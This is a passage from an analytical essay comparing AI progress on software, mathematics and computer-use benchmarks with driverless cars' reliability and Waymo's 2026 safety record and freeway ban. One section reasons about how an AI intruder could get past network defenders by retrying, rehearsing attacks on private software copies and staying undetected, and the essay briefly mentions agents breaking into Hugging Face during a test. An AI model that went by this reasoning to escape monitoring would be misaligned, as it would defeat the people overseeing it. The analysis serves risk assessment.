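Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

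Mitchell and LeCun are in the opposite corner of the table. Mitchell fits the "late" column better than she fits the row, because her main point in Toronto was that AI would stay below human level for a long time. LeCun fits both, but he told the audience that AI could surpass people in the foreseeable future, so "late" in his case means a decade or more, not centuries.

Belrose and Pope argued in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control* that developers have far more power over an AI system than parents or employers have over a person, because they can inspect its workings, rerun it as often as they like and adjust it directly. Placing them in the "soon" column takes some inference, since the essay is about control, not dates. But they were defending systems built with present methods, and Pope expected existing alignment techniques to keep working as those systems improved.

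In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell estimated that superintelligent AI was about eighty years away, which he said was more conservative than a typical researcher's estimate. He still devoted the book to the problem of controlling such AI.

Most of the best-known people in the dispute are on the diagonal from Bengio to LeCun, and Field's figures suggest that views on how powerful AI will become are linked to views on whether people can control it. On his five-point scale, safety researchers averaged 3.57 for the statement that existing methods can produce AGI, and academics averaged 2.40. For the statement that people can always turn AI off, safety researchers averaged 1.29 and academics 2.93. People who expect future AI to be weak will naturally think it is easier to control than people who expect it to be powerful.

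Evidence from driving can move a person between columns but not between rows. Someone who concludes from driverless cars that very capable AI is distant might move from Bengio's position to Russell's. Even then, they might want to start preparing soon, since Bengio expects the necessary laws, regulators and treaties to take many years, if not decades.

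## 2025 and 2026: machines measured at software, mathematics and physical tasks

LeCun's version of the driving rebuttal depends on something like the assumption that driving and computer work both require one ability that machines lack. If so, machines should be poor at both, and progress at one should soon bring progress at the other. Since 2025, researchers have had measurements to check this.

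### Driving on the same scale as software

The main measurements come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It measures a system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and the model usually works several times faster than the expert.

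METR's first time horizons covered only software and research tasks. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) extended the method to competition mathematics, science questions, operating a computer through its screen, and driving.

The researchers measured driving with Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that a person has to supervise. Owners report to a public website how far their cars go between disengagements, which happen when the person takes over or the system stops driving. The researchers converted distance to time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways, and they counted an hour without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task.

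Suppose, using invented figures, that one version of the software averages 100 miles between disengagements and that half of those miles are in cities. Driving them takes two and a half hours. If a disengagement is equally likely in every minute, the car has a 50% chance of driving for ln 2 (about 69%) of that time without one, so its 50% horizon is about 104 minutes.

METR found that machines were improving at everything it looked at, but at very different speeds. In software, science and mathematics, horizons were 50 to 200 minutes and doubling every two to six months. Tesla's horizon was doubling only about once every 20 months, in which time a software horizon that doubled every four months would grow 32-fold.

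That counts against the idea of a single missing ability, though the comparison is rough. Tesla owners may switch the system on only where they expect it to cope. METR thinks Waymo, which has the best safety record, is probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo does not publish the data needed to place it on the scale. Driving was also the only task that METR measured in the real world. The others came from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. These are inexpensive to run and score, so developers can easily train on similar problems. Part of the gap between software and driving may therefore come from comparing test results with real-world performance.

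A more basic problem is that Tesla's horizon measures reliability, while a software horizon depends much more on how difficult a problem the model can solve. METR's guide to its measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because the parts of a long task have to fit together as one piece of work. By that standard an hour of driving is hardly a long task, since the second half-hour is no harder than the first and the driver has to keep getting short, mostly easy things right.

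### The newest results on computers

METR originally found that the software horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and METR (2026) got the same result after enlarging its set of tasks. By May its tests had become too easy for the best models, and it warned that any measured horizon above 16 hours was unreliable.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports new METR results from a set of longer and more open-ended tasks. Relying on a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks AI can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

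The estimated growth rate is more reliable than the 40-hour horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the earlier data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. With an error that large, a horizon estimated at 40 hours could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

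Equal steps on the scale may not be equally hard either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, length barely predicts difficulty for machines. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This makes some of the early growth look less impressive, but it isn't evidence that the trend will fade, because all the recent growth has been on the harder part of the scale.

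AI improved even faster at mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems from the research institute Epoch AI. When its hardest tier appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of that tier in September 2026. At METR's rate for Tesla, the driving horizon would not double in those 14 months.

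A skeptic who thinks driving tests the ability to cope with unfamiliar situations could discount results in mathematics, which has centuries of written examples. ARC-AGI-3 tests that ability more directly, using small computer games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the aim by trying things. People can solve all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that by September GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% on another that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

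In six months, without learning to drive, general-purpose models went from almost complete failure to fair or excellent performance on unfamiliar games that people handle easily. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that poor driving reveals a general inability to deal with the unfamiliar. A narrower version of the claim could still hold, because the games are small, mistakes in them hurt nobody, and nobody tries to stop the player, whereas people would try to stop an escaped system.

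The models still did badly at tasks where success is a matter of judgement and can't be checked automatically, as a proof can. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

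### Mouse clicks and robot arms

The comparison so far is between different machines, since Tesla's software cannot write a program and GPT-6 Astra does not steer a Tesla. It shows that one field can advance much faster than another, but not whether a single general-purpose model would be good at both kinds of task.

The closest METR's 2025 study came to testing such models' physical control was having them operate a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen and moving a pointer. Their time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software. One benchmark's designers had examined a sample of failures and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them. The model often described a sound plan and then missed the button, a small example of Moravec's paradox.

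Despite this weakness, performance on computer use was improving about as fast as performance on software tasks, and was roughly two years behind it. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model, with updated software around it, completes tasks on a web-browsing benchmark 1.9 times as fast as the company's previous system. It also claims that the model can do many everyday tasks faster than the user could. These claims come from the developer and concern speed more than accuracy.

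Delays and mistakes also matter far less on a computer than on the road, because the model can take time to think and can usually repeat a missed click. METR also collected scores for 18 simulated robot-arm tasks, using the length of recorded demonstrations as the human time, but it listed better data on them as future work. Its evidence therefore doesn't show whether a model that handles unfamiliar work on a computer could also control a body. That uncertainty matters for whether AI could do without people's physical work, but much less for whether it could break into systems over the internet.

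### Why driving took so long

Andrej Karpathy, who led the AI research behind Full Self-Driving from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that the delay came from the work of adding "nines" of reliability. A system that succeeds 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two nines, and 99.9% is three. Each further nine cuts the failures to a tenth, and in his experience each takes about as much work as the last. This explanation does not assume that the cars lacked a special kind of understanding.

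Suppose a taxi service needs five nines of reliability, meaning that 99.999% of rides succeed, and each nine takes the same amount of work. A car with one nine, or 90%, looks nearly finished in a demonstration, but its engineers have done only a fifth of the work. Passengers would barely notice later progress. A car with three nines and a car with four would each probably complete a hundred rides without failing, even though the fourth nine took as much work as the first.

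Karpathy also considered self-driving unfinished in 2025, because he uses the term to mean cars driving themselves on such a scale that people no longer need a licence. He thinks AGI is about a decade away, and expects useful agents to take a decade rather than a year.

His account gives skeptics a better argument about timing than LeCun's does. They can argue that getting from an impressive demonstration to dependable work takes a long time, and that people easily underestimate how long, without claiming that today's methods can never produce a good driver or a good agent. But the argument applies only to tasks that require very high reliability.

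### A sixteen-hour horizon at higher standards

How much reliability a time horizon implies is a question for arithmetic. In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, proposed a simple model in 2025. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in the time a person would need, and one failure ruins the whole. The agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. If *T* is its 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

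*P*(success) = 2^(−*t*/*T*)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The formula has the same form as LeCun's for language models, with minutes in place of tokens, and it also does not account for corrected mistakes.

Ord himself revised the model in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had reanalysed METR's data and found that an agent's risk of failing falls the further it gets. The revised formula is

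*P*(success) = 2^(−(*t*/*T*)^*k*)

where *k* is 1 if the risk is constant and less than 1 if it falls. For AI agents *k* is about 0.6. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the two versions give these horizons at higher standards:

| Required success rate | Constant risk (*k* = 1) | Falling risk (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 42 minutes |
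| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 99.9% | 1.4 minutes | 1 second |

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in May 2026, allows a partial check. METR measured its 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes, between the two columns. (Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives 4 hours.) The model's 50% horizon was at or past 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considers its measurements unreliable, so the check is loose. METR's 80% figure is about a fifth of 16 hours, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found the same proportion between the two horizons for earlier models.

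The figures in the bottom rows are too uncertain to take literally. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks would spoil the result. Ord points out that METR's curve fits the data about as well as the falling-risk formula but gives a 99% horizon 20 times longer, which in this example would be about 17 minutes instead of 50 seconds.

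Even on the more generous estimates, an agent that can do two days of expert programming half the time would fail on roughly one in a hundred 15-minute taxi rides if its work were as unforgiving as driving. No city would license a driver that failed so often. A model can therefore look superhuman on METR's chart and still fall far short of the standard for driving a minicab.

The arithmetic also shows why adding a nine of reliability can take much longer in one field than in another. On the constant-risk model, an extra nine on a task of fixed length requires a horizon about ten times longer, or 3.3 doublings. Ord estimated that this would take two years, using METR's original doubling time of seven months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it would take one year, and at the rate METR found for Tesla, five and a half years. If the present trend continued, agents would gain in a few years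 the reliability that took carmakers decades. The trend may not continue, and every estimate here depends on tasks that are tidier than most work.

### Real work is less tidy

Evidence from inside the AI companies suggests that how untidy a task is makes a large difference. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). So on the work OpenAI's staff assign, the 50% horizon appears to be less than four hours, not a week.

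If the agents were equally likely to fail at every point in a task, doubling its length would cut a 46% success rate to 21%, but OpenAI reports a fall only to 35%. The kind of task made more difference than its length, with the agents succeeding at 79% of requests to monitor the training of a model but only 25% of requests to write the code that runs models for users. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed what they ask for as the agents improved, so the rise since March may reflect different tasks as well as better models.

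Naam concludes from such data that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that take about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, 16 minutes at OpenAI. METR-style estimates are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, while someone who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold adjustment would leave a gap of three or four times, plausibly due to vague instructions and results that a computer cannot grade.

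*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports similarly disappointing results. Epoch AI tried six models, including the two that led its index of AI capabilities, on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. Models can also be inconsistent when they repeat a task. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra, launched on 17 November, answered 62.5% of the questions in a data analysis test correctly on all five attempts (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026).

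Computer work therefore has some of the difficulty that delayed driverless cars, and Karpathy's warning about demonstrations applies to it. But agents are already useful at 46%, because a researcher can discard a bad result without the irreversible harm that a crash can do to a passenger.

### Driverless cars as a model for slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use driverless cars differently. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that AI's capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely, but they expect AI to change society slowly, over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers.

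Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish new AI methods from the products people build with them, and both from the time people take to adopt those products. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars improved through a similar cycle, in which better software let the cars drive in harder conditions, which produced better data for improving the software. But the cycle took more than two decades, because no company could safely expand its testing faster than its cars improved. Narayanan and Kapoor call the underlying problem the "capability-reliability gap" and expect it to slow AI wherever errors have serious consequences.

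They are also hopeful about control because of the companies' history. Waymo expanded cautiously and became the leader, Cruise moved faster and lost its licence, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. They think safety caused much of the difference in success. Four companies are a small sample, and Waymo also had a head start and a very rich parent company, but losing its licence plainly set Cruise back.

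On loss of control, they distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world. They would let capability grow but keep it from turning into power. They propose methods from ordinary engineering: giving a system access only to what its task requires, monitoring what it does, and installing circuit breakers that halt it when something looks wrong. They predict that companies will mostly do this unprompted, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth buying.

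Of the skeptics' arguments, Narayanan and Kapoor's is weakened least by improvements in driverless cars. It relies only on driverless cars having taken a long time to develop and on regulators and customers having kept the companies careful, both of which remain true however well the cars now drive. Brooks's and LeCun's arguments relied on driving remaining unsolved.

However, their contrast between AlphaZero and the cars also implies fast progress in programming and much of hacking, where practice is safe and results are easy to check. METR's time horizons fit this prediction well. The implication is awkward for their argument because the slow cycle that protects people from bad robot surgeons offers much less protection from a system that is good at finding holes in software.

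AI companies have also been quick to adopt AI in their own work. By mid-October more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and the agents' working time had grown elevenfold, to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8), and METR attributes most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI. People still direct the research, and Naam cites two economists who think increased spending explains much of the acceleration.

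Narayanan and Kapoor say that risks come mainly from deploying AI, not from developing it. This is a reasonable assumption for cars, which can do little harm in a garage, but a weaker one for AI agents with internet access. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were undergoing a test. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply, objects to the inference as a whole, arguing that AI's effects may well be gradual at first, as those of earlier inventions were, but that this doesn't mean AI will keep behaving like them.

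### A burglar does not need a driver's reliability

The arguments from reliability are weaker for a system that can keep trying with little consequence if it fails, as an intruder in a computer network often can. A success rate too low for a driverless taxi could be enough for such an intruder. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and nothing happens after a failure, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 attempts will succeed.

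Retrying helps only when failures are partly due to luck, and many are not. METR examined the results of GPT-5, a 2025 model with a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks near that length. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying could help only with the mixed third. An agent that lacks a necessary idea may well still lack it on the hundredth attempt, unless it learns something useful from the earlier ones.

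Retrying can also be expensive on long projects. On Ord's first model, the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the length of the task, and *Agent economics a botec on feasibility* argues that this puts long tasks out of reach even if each attempt becomes much cheaper. An agent with a 16-hour horizon would need around 1,000 attempts on average to complete a 160-hour task, which is about a month's work. The revised model, in which the risk of failure falls as the task goes on, gives about 16. So although the revision makes agents look worse at short, safety-critical jobs, it makes them look far better at long jobs where failed attempts are acceptable. Both estimates go well beyond what METR had measured, so nobody knows which is closer to the truth.

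The better reply to the burglar argument is that failed attempts can be detected. Suppose again that each attempt succeeds 10% of the time, and that each failure has some chance of alerting defenders, who then shut the system out permanently.

| Chance of success per attempt | Chance that a failure alerts defenders | Chance of success before discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 69% |
| 10% | 50% | 18% |
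| 1% | 5% | 17% |

Good monitoring thus means an attacker has to be more reliable, though still not as reliable as a driver, since even an 18% chance of a successful break-in would alarm any bank. Defenders also have to tell a real attempt from the many harmless oddities on a busy network, and then act on what they find.

An attacker can avoid much of the noise by practising in private. Anyone can install a copy of widely used software, attack it a thousand times, and then use only the successful method on the real target. A copy of a program behaves almost exactly like the original, whereas the simulated streets on which a carmaker can rehearse leave out much of what happens on real ones. Rehearsal helps much less against the countermeasures people would take once they noticed, and a system trying to stay out of control for months would have room for far fewer failures at that stage.

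## 2026: what driverless cars can and cannot do

Driverless taxis spread across the American South and West while language models were learning to write software. Waymo now gives more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 15 markets, up from about 50,000 a week in May 2024, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, which relays TechCrunch. Nobody sits at the wheel, and in eight cities a 13-year-old can ride alone. The claim that there are no self-driving cars is therefore false. People who make the driving rebuttal need the more careful claim that machines cannot drive as a person can, and whether that is true depends a good deal on the road.

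### Crashes on city streets

Waymo publishes a comparison between its cars and human drivers in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. By the end of June 2026 the cars had driven 271.3 million miles in those areas without a human driver.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone reports an injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
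| An airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's cars had about 182 crashes in which someone was hurt, while people driving the same distance in the same places would have had about 1,023. These counts include crashes that other drivers caused. The figure for serious injuries is based on only about three crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers. Because chance can strongly affect so small a count, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

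Waymo's researchers build the benchmark from police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in ordinary passenger vehicles in the counties where the robotaxis operate, excluding freeways. A federal estimate suggests that about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so the researchers raise the human injury rate to account for them. They also give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because dense districts have more crashes.

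They also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. The second rate is the fair one to compare with a robotaxi's.

The allowance for unreported crashes, which critics could easily challenge, makes only a modest difference. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%. The researchers make no such allowance for airbag crashes, where the reduction is 82%.

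The choice of place matters more. The human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's own rates in the two cities are 0.67 and 0.56. In Los Angeles, Waymo's rate is 65% below the human benchmark. San Francisco supplies 30% of the miles and more than half of the crashes expected of human drivers, so a mistake in its benchmark would noticeably change the overall result. But even if the overall benchmark were twice as high as it should be, Waymo's cars would still have 64% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

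The cars outperform human drivers most at intersections, where Levy and Murnane expected machines to fail. They had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles there, compared with 404 expected for human drivers. Their advantage was much smaller in front-to-rear collisions, with 88 compared with an expected 169, and these make up nearly half of all their injury crashes.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* covers 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, someone hit a Waymo from behind, which a car can do little to prevent. Waymo's own mistakes were mostly excessive caution, which may still do some harm because a car that brakes unexpectedly is easier to hit.

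### Who has checked the figures

Waymo's researchers have published their methods in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data. The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund. It found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four of the five areas, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026)). This reduction is smaller than Waymo's 82%, but the results don't conflict because the institute counted a different set of crashes, including some that hurt nobody. The institute also criticised the federal system for monitoring automated vehicles, which supplies the crash reports that Waymo uses.

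Waymo's cars are newer than most people's, but this explains very little of their better safety record. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models.

David Harkey, the institute's president, said that the cars are safer "on a limited scale" than human drivers, who can be impaired or drowsy. The human average includes people who are drunk, texting or half asleep, and their crashes are poor evidence of how well a person can drive. A fairer test of ability would compare the cars with sober, attentive drivers, but Waymo says it cannot easily calculate a crash rate for them because nobody records how many miles they drive. The data therefore show that the cars are safer than the current mix of drivers, but not that they are more skilful than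 a good driver.

The figures leave out much of what critics complain about. In March 2026 a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) points out that such incidents seldom appear in the crash reports companies must file. The five areas also get almost no snow.

### What 271 million miles show about deaths

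Deaths are too rare for the same kind of comparison, and Waymo does not yet publish one. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked out how far a fleet would have to drive to settle the matter. If *r* is the fleet's number of deaths per mile, the chance that it drives *n* miles without a death is approximately

*P*(no deaths) = e^(−*rn*)

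At the American average they used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the chance of driving 275 million miles without a death is 5%. Driving that far without a death would therefore show, with 95% confidence, that a fleet is no deadlier than the average. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover the distance. Waymo's fleet, at four million miles a week, covers it in 69 weeks.

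Waymo's 271.3 million miles are almost exactly what the calculation asks for, but people have died in crashes that involved its cars. There have been at least three deaths:

- In San Francisco in January 2025, a Tesla travelling at about 95 miles an hour ran into several stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo, and a 27-year-old man died (Humanoid Liability's *waymo 2025 incident tracker*).
- In Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, a motorcyclist hit the back of an empty Waymo that was slowing to turn right. Another car then ran over the motorcyclist and its driver fled, according to Boing Boing's *waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in tempe arizona* (2025). The company's federal filing, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, adds that the Waymo was yielding to a pedestrian.
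- In Dallas in August 2026, a car hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026)).

On these accounts, the Waymo's driving caused none of the deaths. It would be tempting to leave them out, but the American average includes every death on the road, whoever was to blame, so a fair comparison has to include them too. The deaths in San Francisco and Tempe fall within the 271.3 million miles. RAND's method extends to fleets that have had some deaths:

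| Deaths in 271.3 million miles | Highest plausible rate per 100 million miles (95% confidence) | Total miles needed to show a rate no worse than 1.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 275 million |
| 1 | 1.75 | 435 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 578 million |

With two deaths, Waymo's observed rate is 0.74 per 100 million miles, below the average. But a fleet with the average death rate would have two or fewer deaths 43% of the time over the distance Waymo's cars have driven, so we can't conclude from the death count alone that they kill less often than human drivers do.

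The test is rather harsh on Waymo in how it counts fatal crashes involving several cars. In the national figure, the death is spread over the miles of all the cars, while the table counts it entirely against Waymo. But the test is also lenient, because it treats the fleet as a single unchanging driver. Waymo keeps updating its software, and a new version could be worse than the one that produced the good record.

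Serious injuries are better evidence for now. Many kinds of crash cause both serious injuries and deaths, so a fleet with 95% fewer of the two combined is unlikely to be deadlier than human drivers. Waymo has also simulated its software in reconstructions of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo ran these simulations itself, so they deserve less weight than the road data.

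### The freeway ban

This record excludes freeways, where Waymo has had its worst year. It began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025 in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Dmitri Dolgov, its co-chief executive, called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master", as Ethan Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. Freeways are usually simpler than city streets, with no cyclists or left turns across traffic. The hard part is handling exceptions, such as roadworks and police operations, at much higher speed.

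In April and May 2026 Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones in Arizona and California. A passenger told CBS News that his car sped up as it passed construction signs, and police chased it (CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo stopped freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. A robotaxi recall generally means a software update. Waymo resumed freeway rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

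The correction did not work. Between 1 October and 6 November, eight cars drove into freeway lanes that workers or police had closed with cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles. Waymo narrowed the cars' operating domain on 6 November, but three days later three more cars drove into a work zone marked with cones. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports these details from Waymo's filing with the federal safety regulator. None of the 11 entries caused a collision or an injury.

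California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". It cited an incident on 5 November in which three cars entered a construction zone near Burlingame, and another the next day in which a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere it offered them, including Miami and Austin (Kelety 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, Associated Press). The cars still carry passengers on ordinary streets, and Waymo continues to test on freeways with people behind the wheel.

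The ban still appears to be in force. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that Waymo must show the DMV it has corrected the fault before the ban can be lifted, and that in late November it was still working on a remedy for the closed lanes. FOX 13's *Waymo expands driverless rides to teens in Tampa, other U.S. cities*, from early December, describes the withdrawal but gives no sign of a return.

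Andrew Hawkins, transportation editor of The Verge, said that most human drivers would have had no trouble with these situations (KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways* (2026)). He is probably right, although people sometimes drive into roadworks. Waymo has driven too few freeway miles to compare its crash rate there with that of human drivers.

The fault came back after a recall, which helps the capability skeptics' case. Closed lanes seem to be many different situations, since every crew sets out its cones and trucks a little differently, and the cars had not learned what those situations have in common. If closed lanes were a single odd situation, one correction should have fixed the fault.

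A second recall in November followed a collision in May at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic by hand. A Waymo recognised the officer's signal to stop, and stopped. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from view. When the junction looked clear, the car set off, though the officer had not waved it on, and hit another vehicle. Waymo found that its software did not reliably keep following an instruction once the person giving it was out of sight.

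Two of the three abilities on Cremer and Whittlestone's tentative list of canaries were memory and reasoning about things that are not visible, so a skeptic could treat this crash as slight evidence that the cars lack a general ability. It could equally be an ordinary programming fault. Waymo has identified only one collision from this cause and has already updated the software. If the update works in varied conditions, a programming fault will look like the more likely explanation.

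Waymo's cars have had other failures besides those on freeways. In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars after several passed school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing. In May 2026 it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were driving into flooded streets, and floodwater washed one off a road in San Antonio. Its cars also shut down in San Francisco during a power cut. Few of these failures add to the injury figures, so the cars can have an excellent safety record and still make mistakes that would seem bizarre from a human driver.

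### Help from people elsewhere

Remote assistance suits ordinary streets, where a car can stop and wait for advice, but it works badly on a freeway. Hawkins pointed out that communication delays become a serious problem at 70 miles an hour. At that speed, a car travels about 500 feet in the five seconds a remote worker might take to look at the scene and answer, and stopping in a live lane to wait would also be dangerous. The freeway service therefore tests how well the cars can drive without help, and the results have been poor.

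Waymo would not tell Senator Markey's staff how often its cars request remote advice, so it is hard to say how much they rely on it. The known staffing gives a rough upper limit. About 70 people on duty can supply 4,200 minutes of attention an hour, and the fleet drives a combined 24,000 miles or so in an average hour. If each request takes one minute, the cars could ask for help at most about once every six miles. Waymo has published nothing that rules out that rate or a much lower one, such as once every 600 miles.

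Waymo answers that remote assistance has been part of the design from the start, and that an independent audit found its programme in line with the industry's best practice. This addresses whether the arrangement is responsible, but not how much of the cars' competence in unusual situations comes from the people who advise them. The second question matters more for the driving rebuttal.

Help from remote staff doesn't explain the crash record, however. When another driver runs a red light, the car has about a second to react, which is too little time for remote staff to study a video feed and reply. The reduction in crashes at junctions must therefore come almost entirely from the car's own driving.

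### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese services

Tesla's driverless service is growing fast from a small base. Tesla had 42 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas in May 2026 and more than 1,500 in November, but the service carries passengers only in Texas and Florida, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). The company says its driverless taxis have caused no injuries since they started in Austin in mid-2025. Without the number of miles driven, that claim is nearly useless for comparing them with human drivers. At Waymo's benchmark rate, for example, human drivers would have a 69% chance of driving 100,000 miles without an injury crash.

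Federal regulators opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab the day after it launched in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Amazon's Zoox also says its cars are safer than human drivers. American companies other than Waymo publish few or no mileage figures, and no national rule requires them to.

Waymo's success is not unique, since China has driverless taxis on a comparable scale. Baidu's service, Apollo Go, reported more than 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025. The number of rides does not measure how safely the cars drive.

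### Which meanings of "cannot drive" still hold

No car can yet drive everywhere a person can, which is what Level 5 automation requires. Waymo's northernmost service is in Denver, its Las Vegas service area covers 24 square miles, and in November it lost the use of freeways open to even newly licensed drivers. Its year on the freeways gives no reason to expect Level 5 soon.

Driverless cars also still fail in rare cases, but people do too, so this helps the rebuttal only if the cars' failures are worse or reveal something about the cars. Judged by injuries, their failures on city streets are no worse than people's, but they have different causes. People crash mostly because they are careless, tired or drunk, and would have known what to do if they had been paying attention. A driverless car that drives between traffic cones makes that mistake while monitoring the road.

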